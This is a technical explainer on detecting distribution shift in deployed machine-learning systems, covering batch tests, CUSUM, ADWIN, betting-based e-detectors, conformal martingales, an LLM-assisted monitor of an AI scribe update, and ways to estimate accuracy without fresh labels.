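A classifier's outputs contain little information about anything unrelated to its task. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays. The KS method, run on the outputs of a pneumonia model, detected fewer than 5% of these changes. With 250 mammogram exams, the KS method detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on more general image features detected at least 80%. Those features came from networks trained on other tasks or without labels.

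But the general features did worse when the disease became more or less common, detecting fewer than half of such shifts on average. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of test and corrected for the extra comparisons. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every shift they tried more than 80% of the time. Using both makes sense because an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of shift is coming.

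They also used the two tests to identify the type of shift. Their software estimates how common the disease has become, resamples the reference images to match, and compares again. If the difference disappears, it reports label shift; otherwise, the images themselves have changed. With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of label shifts. It assumes that the right answer for each image hasn't changed, and it can't check this without labels.

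The classifier test has also done much better than it did in 2018. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 photographs of retinas and simulated changes in who was being screened. The classifier test beat both MMD and KS overall. After training on 500 images from each population, it detected every shift towards poorer image quality or patients with other eye diseases in test samples of 500.

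A shift to female patients only was much harder to detect, because people can't tell a patient's sex from a retina photograph. The classifier test needed 30,000 training images to detect that shift 79% of the time, and the other methods failed. With 1,000 training images, its detection rate was between 4% and 8%, about the rate of false alarms. This fits the earlier results, since a classifier has to learn the difference before it can detect it. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small samples because half of the recent data goes to training. A clinic with 100 new images would do better with a test on existing features, while one with tens of thousands has enough to train a classifier.

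Comparing batches of inputs can reveal shifts that checking inputs one at a time would miss. Suppose a screening service for a whole region starts to receive most of its patients from one hospital. Each new image would have been ordinary before, so an outlier detector would not flag it, as Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*. The shift can still change the system's overall accuracy if it performs better at some hospitals than others. Their tumour detector was trained on slides from five hospitals, yet its accuracy ranged from 76% at one of them to 93% at another.

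Outlier detectors can also miss unusual inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors, including on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. Most did worse when the ink's colour differed from the lesion's. Black ink was harder to detect than red, even though black looks less like anything the model had learned to examine. Batch tests that use features from the same kind of model could well miss similar inputs, though the study didn't include such tests.

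Tamang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had still not settled on a best practice for complex data such as images.

### Too much data and too many features

With more data, smaller changes become statistically significant. Suppose the tax assistant's mix moves from 80/20 to 78/22, which lowers accuracy by half a point. In a comparison of 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions, chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, so the test raises no alarm. With 10,000 of each, chance would produce it about once in 2,500 times, so the test raises an alarm about a change that no user would notice. A fixed PSI threshold would avoid this alarm, because the index is only about 0.002 for this change.

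Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that combines the advantages of both. It checks whether the share of any category has moved by more than a tolerance the operator chose beforehand, rather than whether anything has changed at all, and its threshold takes sample size into account. The tax assistant's operator could derive the tolerance from accuracy. Each percentage point of questions that moves from group A to group B lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, so an operator willing to lose 5 points of accuracy could set the tolerance at 20 percentage points. Operators who don't know their system's accuracy for each group have to guess the tolerance.

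Testing many features separately also produces more false alarms. If 14 independent features are each tested at the 5% level every day, at least one gives a false alarm on 51% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁴). With 10,000 features, about 500 give false alarms each day. Repeating the tests daily adds more, especially if the windows overlap, as *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes.

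Datasets at Meta can have tens of thousands of features. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system there that alerted engineers when the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

KS tests also raised too many alerts. Shankar and colleagues explain that the KS statistic can be large even if only 1% of values are corrupted. But the statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and corrupting 1% of values can change that gap by at most one percentage point. A more likely cause is that Meta's samples were large enough to make a one-point gap statistically significant. Shankar and colleagues had more success with the Wasserstein distance, which measures the whole area between the curves.

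The GATE system groups features that tend to move together and monitors averages for each group. On Instagram data, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. GATE was designed to catch corrupted data before the next retraining, which is a narrower task than detecting drift, but correlated features cause the same problem in both.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler. With 14 features, each has to be significant at the 0.36% level instead of 5%, which also makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but led to missed drift. However, the paper's detailed counts of false alarms are the same with and without it, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the trade-off is. In *Failing Loudly*, ten corrected KS tests did about as well as a single MMD test, which surprised the researchers.

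### How the choice of window hides slow change

*Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (2022) lists several options for the reference window, which can stay fixed, slide forward with time, or keep growing. Suppose the tax assistant's mix moves from 80/20 to 40/60 by one percentage point a week. If the operator compares each week with the previous one, PSI stays below 0.001 for all 40 weeks and never triggers an alarm. If the operator compares each week with the launch sample instead, PSI passes 0.25 in week 23, three weeks after the loss of accuracy reaches 5 points.

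A fixed reference is therefore better for detecting slow change, but it also picks up seasonal and holiday changes. Shankar and colleagues compare each new day with individual earlier days, so that a Monday can be matched with other weekdays as well as weekends. They warn that comparing a Monday only with the Sunday before it, or with an average of past days, triggers alerts for ordinary weekly patterns.

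A short recent window shows sudden changes quickly but is noisy, while a long one can reveal small changes but dilutes recent ones with older data. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) observes that few researchers study the choice of data to compare, although it is among the most important factors in detecting drift. Operators can run two comparisons, such as yesterday against last month and last month against the same month last year, but each extra comparison adds false alarms.

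### Testing by segment

An overall comparison can miss a large change in a small group. Suppose 5% of the tax assistant's users are landlords, and the share of their questions about property abroad rises from 10% to 40%. If nobody else asks about it, these questions rise from 0.5% to 2% of the total. The PSI is 0.54 among landlords but only 0.02 overall, far below any alarm threshold.

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) also found, in simulated data, that common detectors flagged drift in a subgroup only when the subgroup made up a large part of the dataset. Changes can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of two shifts among loan applicants, one lowering predicted risk and the other raising it, that leave the average unchanged.

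Testing each segment separately avoids this dilution but requires much more data. Suppose an operator wants an 80% chance of detecting that one type of question has risen from 20% to 30% of all questions, and knows the old share precisely. One test on all users needs about 140 recent questions. If the operator divides users into 20 equal segments and applies the Bonferroni correction, each segment needs about 250, or 5,000 in total. A service that receives 100 questions a day would need 50 days to collect them, instead of two days for the single test.

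Testing only a few segments where a change would matter most therefore takes less work. Performance can differ considerably between segments. In the retina study, the model caught between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the ethnic group. For the tax assistant, splitting users into employees and self-employed people is enough to separate the questions it answers well from those it often gets wrong.

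Operators don't always know which segments to choose. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) presents a tool that finds candidate subgroups during training and monitors them after deployment. It detected drift that methods applied to the whole dataset missed, but so far it needs labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a test that first looks for any sufficiently large subgroup on which the model's performance has dropped too far, then for variables that might explain the drop. Operators care more about such a drop than about a change in inputs, but the test requires evidence about performance, which a comparison of inputs can't supply.

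## Watching a stream and raising an alarm in time

Operators usually repeat a batch comparison every day or week, so false alarms accumulate. If nothing has changed and each day's test uses fresh data and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one day, 79% after 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰) and 99% after 90.

Pooling the data slows the rise in false alarms but doesn't stop it. If the operator adds each day's data to everything collected earlier and tests the total, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests and 37% after 100. It keeps rising because the measured difference fluctuates at random, and crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger an alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that the chance reaches 100% if testing can go on indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated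 a survey with no real effect 1,000 times, checked the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500, and found far more false positives than the nominal 5%.

### Run length and delay

Most monitors will eventually raise a false alarm, so designers try to control how often this happens. The **average run length** is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a daily test at the 5% level on fresh data, it is 20 days. The **detection delay** is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

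A stricter threshold lengthens both the average run length between false alarms and the detection delay. Suppose a real change moves the daily test statistic by two standard errors. At the 5% level, the average run length is 20 days, and the test detects the change on about half of all days, so the average delay is two days. At the 0.1% level, the average run length rises to 1,000 days, but the test detects the change on only one day in ten, so the average delay rises to ten days.

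Run lengths also need to be converted into time. A run length of 1,000 observations means a false alarm roughly every three years for a monitor that checks one number a day, and every ten days for one that checks 100 answers a day.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that an average run length can hide early false alarms. A monitor that raised a false alarm at observation 1 half the time and at observation 1,999 otherwise would have an average run length of 1,000, but it would be too unreliable to use. Some newer methods therefore add a second guarantee. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), a monitor with a guaranteed average run length of A has at most an m/A chance of a false alarm in its first m observations. If A is 1,000, the chance of a false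 alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 10%.

### CUSUM

The daily test on fresh data ignores yesterday's evidence. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total so that small deviations in the same direction add up:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + y(t) − k)

Here y(t) is how far the new observation lies above its normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to catch. Subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. The max stops the total from falling below zero, so a long quiet period can't leave a negative total that hides a later change. The monitor raises an alarm when C(t) passes a limit h. A second total does the same for decreases.

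The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a normal average of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. After observation 7, the true average rises to about 56.5.

| Observation | Value | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
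| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the change. No value is more than three standard deviations from 50, so a Shewhart chart, which checks each observation separately against that limit, would have raised no alarm.

| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (average run length) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
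| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects small shifts about four times as fast, though the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts. Lowering CUSUM's alarm threshold, h, from 5 to 4 would cut the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from about 10 observations to 8, but the average number of observations before a false alarm would fall from 465 to about 168. After a repair, an operator can start CUSUM's running total at h/2 instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the average is still off by one standard deviation, the alarm then comes after about 6 observations instead of 10, while the average number before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

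CUSUM can also multiply the score instead of adding to it. Suppose the tax assistant's operator wants to detect a shift from 80/20 to 40/60 in the mix of employees and self-employed people. A question from a self-employed person is three times as likely under the new mix (60% against 20%), so it triples the score. A question from an employee is half as likely (40% against 80%), so it halves the score. Any score below 1 goes back to 1 before the next question. After the shift, the score takes roughly a dozen questions to climb from 1 to 100.

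However, this monitor responds only to the kind of change its designer expected. If the mix moved to 95/5 instead, or if landlords started asking about property abroad, the score would mostly stay low. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects more generally that CUSUM and the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure assume a great deal about the data before and after the change.

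### ADWIN

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a method that doesn't require the operator to choose a window length. It keeps a window of recent values that grows while nothing changes. After each new value, it checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it signals drift and shortens the window by discarding the older part.

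ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, so false alarms can still add up over a long stream. Operators often feed it the model's errors, which requires labels, but *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any numeric input. So it can also track a model's uncertainty, although a rule change like the one in the tax example might not affect that uncertainty.

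### Detection as a betting game

The multiplying factors in the tax example, 3 and ½, are also the pay-offs of a fair bet. While the mix is 80/20, a gambler who bets that the next question will come from a self-employed person multiplies her money by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so she cannot expect to gain. Once the mix is 40/60, the average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. A large gain is therefore evidence that the mix has changed.

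Statisticians call her wealth an e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define this as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned the idea into a general way of detecting changes. Before each observation, the bettor receives one new unit of money, adds it to what she already has and places a bet. One version of her total wealth is:

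M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λ r(t)), with M(0) = 0

Here r(t) is the return on the bet, which must average zero or less if nothing has changed, and λ sets how much she risks. She needs the new units because nobody knows when the change will come, and a bettor given only one unit at launch could lose nearly all of it before then.

If the alarm level is 100, the average run length is at least 100 observations. The bettor receives one unit per observation, and if nothing has changed, she cannot expect to hold more than she has received. She holds at least 100 units when the alarm sounds, so she must have received at least 100 units on average by then.

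In the idealised case where every return is zero, M(t) = t and the alarm comes at observation 100. In a second idealised case, M starts from zero and λr(t) is 0.25 at every observation after a change. The wealth then rises through 1.25, 2.81, 4.77 and 7.21, reaching 85.9 at observation 13 and 108.7 at observation 14, when the alarm sounds.

| Alarm level | Alarm if every return is zero | Alarm if λr = 0.25 every time |
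|---|---|---|
| 100 | observation 100 | observation 14 |
| 1,000 | observation 1,000 | observation 24 |
| 10,000 | observation 10,000 | observation 35 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer multiplies the detection delay by only 2.5, because winnings compound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that when the run length (the average time before a false alarm) is very long, the best achievable delay grows with its logarithm. That delay also depends on how much the new data differ from the old.

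Real returns go up and down, so the bettor loses some bets even after a change, and the alarm may take longer than 14 observations. When nothing has changed, a gain of 25% followed by a loss of 25% leaves her with 94% of her money, so false alarms usually come later than the guarantee requires. The first case shows that an alarm can sound without any evidence, because 100 units have gone in. A busy service would therefore need an alarm level far above 100.

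Shin and colleagues tested their method on the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, won or lost each game. The bettor could profit only if the team's average margin rose above −1, and the researchers set the run length to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. After the team had four poor seasons, the alarm came in 2014–15, when LeBron James returned. An operator could likewise define "no change" as an average that stays within a tolerance, so that the bettor gains nothing from small or welcome changes.

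### Conformal test martingales

Sometimes an operator doesn't know what the data will look like after a change, or even how to describe them before it. A conformal test martingale avoids both problems by betting on ranks ("martingale" is the mathematical term for a bettor's wealth in a fair game). Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the steps:

1. Software gives each observation a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error.
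2. It works out p, the share of observations so far that are at least as strange as the newest one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. The bettor stakes money on where p will fall. If she expects stranger observations, she can multiply her wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5). A very strange observation with p = 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, while an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

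In the basic version, the bettor starts with one unit and adds no more money. If nothing has changed, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This is a stronger guarantee than an average run length of 100. In one test on wine-quality data in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the wealth began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

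That guarantee can lead to a long delay if the change comes late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, because the bettor has by then lost most of her money. Their version opens new bets at every step, with smaller and smaller stakes so that the total stays limited. In a simulation, it was about 350 times faster at detecting the change that came latest.

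Standard conformal martingales also react to harmless changes. The weighted version by Prinster and colleagues is designed to ignore mild covariate shift. Like weighted conformal prediction, it gives old observations more weight when they resemble the new ones, and a classifier estimates the weights. If those estimates are good and the correct answer for each input stays the same, the bettor cannot expect to gain.

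Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data, changing the mix of cases after the first 500 of 3,000. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. The standard martingale raised one anyway, while the weighted one did not. When they simulated concept drift on three datasets, the two versions detected it about equally fast, with average delays of 115 to 192 observations. A sequential test on error rates with the same 1% limit on false alarms had average delays of 475 to 813.

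A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps identify the cause. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for the reweighting to correct. If only the weighted one rises, concept drift is more likely. But the weighted martingale needs the true label for every observation, so it cannot give an early warning where labels take a year to arrive.

### Learning what to bet on

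Someone still has to choose the strangeness score, which is hard for text and images. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes the problem as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A monitor that counts how many restaurant reviews mention the ambience quickly detects a change in that number but may miss other changes. One that measures how far each review is from a typical review can detect many kinds of change, but each only weakly, because one altered feature has little effect on the distance when hundreds of others stay the same.

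Older methods fix the measure in advance to keep false alarms under control. An operator who searches past data for whatever looks unusual, then tests it on the same data, will nearly always find something. In the betting game, the measure can change at every step, as long as the bettor chooses it before seeing the next observation. Zhou and colleagues' monitor works as follows:

1. It guesses when a change might have happened by finding the point at which the observations before and after differ most.
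2. It trains a simple classifier to tell the earlier observations from the later ones.
3. When the next observation arrives, the classifier scores how much it looks like the later ones, from 0 to 1. It also scores a calibration set, a small reference sample that it never trains on.
4. The return is the new observation's score minus the calibration set's average score, and λ is 0.5.

If a new observation scores 0.8 and the calibration set averages 0.3, the return is 0.5 and wealth grows by 25%, as in the idealised example. If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, so new observations should score no higher on average than the calibration set.

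The calibration set only approximates the reference distribution, so the run-length guarantee becomes exact only as the set grows very large. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration observations, the average run length met its target in nearly every case, but it fell short with 10 observations and a target of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 30 in their experiments. The simulation results are averages over many calibration sets, whereas an operator has only one and uses it for every bet. If half of all reference observations have some feature, the share in a set of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and an unrepresentative set could cause an early false alarm.

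The classifier can use either embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces for each text or image, or concepts proposed by a language model (GPT-4.1 mini in this study). To propose concepts, the language model lists key phrases for each observation, and software groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns these topics into yes/no questions, such as "Does the review mention the ambiance?", and answers them for each observation. An ensemble averages the wealth from the embedding and concept monitors.

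Zhou and colleagues altered how often a feature appeared in restaurant reviews and bird photographs. They also used clinical notes drafted by a real AI scribe.

| Stream | Change | Share before and after | Fastest learning monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | More mention ambience | 52% → 88% | Concepts, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | More yellow bills | 17% → 64% | Ensemble, then concepts |
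| Bird photographs | More white crowns | 30% → 95% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| AI scribe notes | Update to the scribe | not known | Ensemble and embeddings |

They compared these with conformal martingales that used fixed scores. On the reviews, the concept monitor was only slightly slower than an "oracle" that was given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor based on the text's similarity to a description of reviews about ambience was slow, even though the topic was right. Apparently, describing a change in words doesn't guarantee a good measure of it in an embedding. For yellow bills, the same approach did about as well as learning from embeddings alone.

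Zhou and colleagues plot the delays for a range of run lengths and rank the monitors, but don't give a single delay for each. If a stream ended without an alarm, they counted the delay as the number of observations after the change, which was 300 for reviews and birds and 150 for the scribe. This understates the delays of the slowest monitors. The changes they created were large, and a smaller one, such as a rise from 52% to 55%, would take much longer to detect.

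### The AI scribe

The scribe data came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to the draft's "history of present illness" section.

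All the learning monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. The embedding monitors did better here than the concept monitors, probably because the update changed the structure and length of the whole draft, and concepts work best when only one or two features change. The hospital's AI team still found the concept monitor more useful because it showed what had changed.

Across 18 runs, the concept monitor ended with 72 questions. Of these, 46 were about unneeded content, such as whether the clinician had removed redundant sections. For these questions, the average share of notes with a yes answer fell from 79% to 60%. Another 21 were about clinical corrections, and their average rose from 56% to 61%.

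Fewer deletions could mean that the drafts had improved, or that clinicians had started to trust them too much and stopped checking. Edits alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Rheumatologists reported that the new drafts were better structured and contained less unnecessary information, which supports the first. The rise in clinical corrections also counts against a general decline in checking, though it could mean that the shorter drafts left out more. On balance, the alarm probably detected an improvement, so it was correct about drift but was not evidence of harm.

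This evidence comes from a single update. Zhou and colleagues built each test stream by drawing notes at random from the two periods. Every stream used 150 of the 190 later notes, so the repeated runs overlap heavily. They checked the run lengths of the other learning monitors on unchanged reviews and photographs, but not on scribe notes. For the concept monitor, they argue that the guarantee carries over because the language model only chooses which features to use.

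The monitor also needs a quiet period before it can start. For the scribe, it used 30 notes for calibration and placed no bets on the next 75. At five notes a day, those 105 notes take three weeks. After the update, the department produced about three notes a day, so every ten notes of delay meant another three days. The concept monitor typically cost $13.59 for a stream of 250 notes, or about 5 cents a note. It also requires the language model that answers the questions to stay the same. If the provider changes the model without notice, the answers can shift even though the notes haven't. LLM judges have the same problem.

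### When observations depend on one another

Zhou and colleagues assume that observations are independent, meaning that one can't be used to predict the next, and that they all come from the same source until the change. Drawing notes at random makes this roughly true in their tests, because it breaks up any sequence of similar notes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas make the same assumption, but real conversations violate it. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and that retrieved documents and tools also link one exchange to the next.

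Suppose an accountant asks the tax assistant 24 questions in a row about the same client. After the first ten, the classifier might learn what they have in common and win its bets on the other 14. If each win adds 25%, the wealth passes 100 and the alarm sounds, even though the service's users and their questions haven't changed.

Some methods allow some dependence between observations. Prinster and colleagues' theory lets a new observation depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. They added this condition after finding that earlier versions of their main theorem were wrong without it, though the correction did not affect their experiments. A follow-up question would usually break the condition because it depends heavily on the message just before it. Shin and colleagues' run-length guarantee does not require independence, but it does require the expected return to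 be zero or less given everything that has happened so far. After the accountant's tenth question, the next one will probably be about the same client, so the expected return is positive and the guarantee fails.

Xie recommends analysing whole interactions instead of single exchanges, and looking for changes in how a score behaves given its recent history. A simpler option is to sample one message per user per day, which removes most bursts but leaves fewer observations, so detecting a change takes more days. Weekly cycles would remain, so the calibration set should include every day of the week. The operator can also take data from a past period with no known changes, replay it in its original order, and count the alarms the monitor raises.

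## Estimating accuracy when correct answers are late or missing

Operators could check whether a system is making more mistakes by grading its recent outputs, but in many fields the correct answers come late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of card fraud, which may be discovered only through an investigation or a chargeback. Engineers therefore track changes in the inputs, even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

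Several methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled recent inputs, the model's outputs and labelled cases from the reference period.

### Averaging the model's confidence

If a model's confidence is right, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Take the better version of the tax assistant, which states 95% confidence to employees and 70% to the self-employed. When the mix changes from 80/20 to 40/60, its average confidence becomes

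0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

This is also its true accuracy, and the operator didn't have to grade any new answers. After the rule change, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but the true accuracy is 82%.

The method worked in the first case because confidence matched accuracy within each group. The average confidence of the version that assigns 90% confidence to every answer would have stayed at 90%.

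A variant starts from the accuracy measured at launch and subtracts the fall in average confidence since then. If the model was five points too confident at launch and still is, the error cancels out. But covariate shift often makes overconfidence worse, and then the estimate is still too high.

### Counting the confident cases

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy from confidence scores without assuming that each score is the true probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled reference cases right. The operator picks a threshold that exactly 900 of those cases' confidence scores exceed. If 820 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases score above it, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

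The 900 cases above the threshold need not be the 900 correct ones, since some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence answers are right. At launch the two groups are the same size, and the estimate stays accurate as long as they remain so.

The share of answers that score above a threshold doesn't always match accuracy after the mix of users changes. Suppose a tax assistant launches with 80% of its questions coming from employees and 20% from the self-employed. All of its answers to employees score above the threshold, along with half of its answers to the self-employed. The estimated accuracy is 80% + 10% = 90%, which is correct. If the mix then changes to 40% employees and 60% self-employed, the estimate falls to 40% + 30% = 70%, which is ten points too low.

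On real data, the threshold method usually did better than the alternatives. Garg and colleagues compared five methods after recalibrating each model with temperature scaling. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test data | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | Reweighting | Disagreement of two models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
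| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Without recalibration, average confidence was off by 33.5 points on the satellite images.

In the last row, the model was tested on subgroups that were absent from its training data, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Every method did badly on this test. An estimate that is typically off by 11 points is of little use to an operator with a tolerance of 5.

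Learning from earlier shifts helped only partly. On the living things, Garg and colleagues used labelled data from shifts within familiar kinds to learn how much accuracy falls when confidence falls. For new kinds, this cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 points to 13.3, but the threshold method, without such training, was off by 10.2.

### Reweighting old labelled cases

Operators can also make the old labelled data resemble the new inputs. Each old case gets a weight equal to the new share of inputs like it divided by the old share. Suppose the tax assistant's operator has 1,000 graded questions from launch:

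- The 800 questions from employees include 40 errors. Each counts for 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, so the errors add up to 20.
- The 200 questions from self-employed people include 60 errors. Each counts for 0.60 / 0.20 = 3, so the errors add up to 180.

The weighted total is 200 errors in 1,000 questions, which gives the correct accuracy of 80%. The estimate is noisier than before because 200 old questions now make up 60% of it. The 1,000 weighted labels estimate accuracy about as precisely as 500 unweighted ones would.

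Reweighting can't help with inputs that are unlike anything in the old data. For example, if no landlord asked about property abroad at launch, the old data contains no such questions to give more weight to.

It can also mislead when the inputs change because of a fault. Leest and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario customers became less active, and in another a failed database join put zeros in the activity records of a random half of them. Both look like falling activity, but only the first makes cancellations more likely. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

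| What happened | Assume nothing changed | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Database join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

After the join failure, reweighting gave a worse estimate than assuming nothing had changed. It gave extra weight to customers who had truly been inactive at launch, and they were far more likely to cancel than the active customers whose records now showed zeros. A method that made the opposite assumption, that the records had changed but the customers hadn't, was off by 0.05 after the join failure but by 0.41 when customers really became less active. Checking the data pipeline should therefore come before reweighting.

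### Disagreement between models

Two models that fit the old data equally well can still differ on unfamiliar inputs, and where they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest way to use this is to train the same model twice with different random settings and take the rate of disagreement as an estimate of the error rate. The estimate can be erratic. In a comparison by Garg and colleagues, it was off by about 6 points on satellite images and 18 on Amazon reviews.

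Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement to raise an alarm instead of to estimate accuracy. Their method, D3M, avoids training a second model:

1. The developer trains a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
2. On batches of unlabelled reference data, software draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range. For each batch, it records the largest share of inputs on which any alternative differs from the model's normal prediction.
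3. After deployment, it does the same with a batch of recent inputs. If the result is higher than in 90% of the reference batches, it raises an alarm.

D3M draws its alternatives from one model's uncertainty, so it is closer to measuring confidence than the word "disagreement" suggests. It needs no training data after deployment, which matters to hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device. Detectron, an older method, needs the training data and trains new models on each batch.

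Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods, along with the classifier test, on shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Data | D3M (10 / 50) | Detectron (10 / 50) | Classifier test (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% / 69% | 24% / 82% | 15% / 98% |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 40% / 74% | 37% / 83% | 3% / 4% |
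| Camelyon17 slides, other hospitals | 89% / 99% | 97% / 96% | 11% / 59% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron, but its results on the heart data varied widely between training runs. With batches of 20, it detected only 25% of the shifts in that data, a lower rate than with batches of 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the noise and suggest using larger batches.

D3M was also applied to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. Trained on records from before 2018, the model lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and patients of other ages were then added, its performance fell, and D3M and all the other methods raised the alarm. The results from the later years are therefore better evidence for D3M, since methods that react to any change in the inputs raised more false alarms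 in those years.

The proof that disagreement tracks real deterioration assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. Even when that is true, the method detects harmful shifts hardly more often than it raises false alarms if the alternatives already disagree as much on old inputs as on new ones.

### What no label-free method can detect

Confidence, the count above a threshold, the weights and the rate of disagreement depend only on the inputs and on models trained on old data, so they stay the same after the tax rule changes.

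| Method | Mix becomes 40/60 (true accuracy 80%) | Tax rule changes (true accuracy 82%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, right within each group | 80% | 90% |
| Threshold, as in the example | 70% | 90% |
| Reweighting | 80% | 90% |
| Disagreement | rises if the alternatives differ more on self-employed people's questions | does not change |

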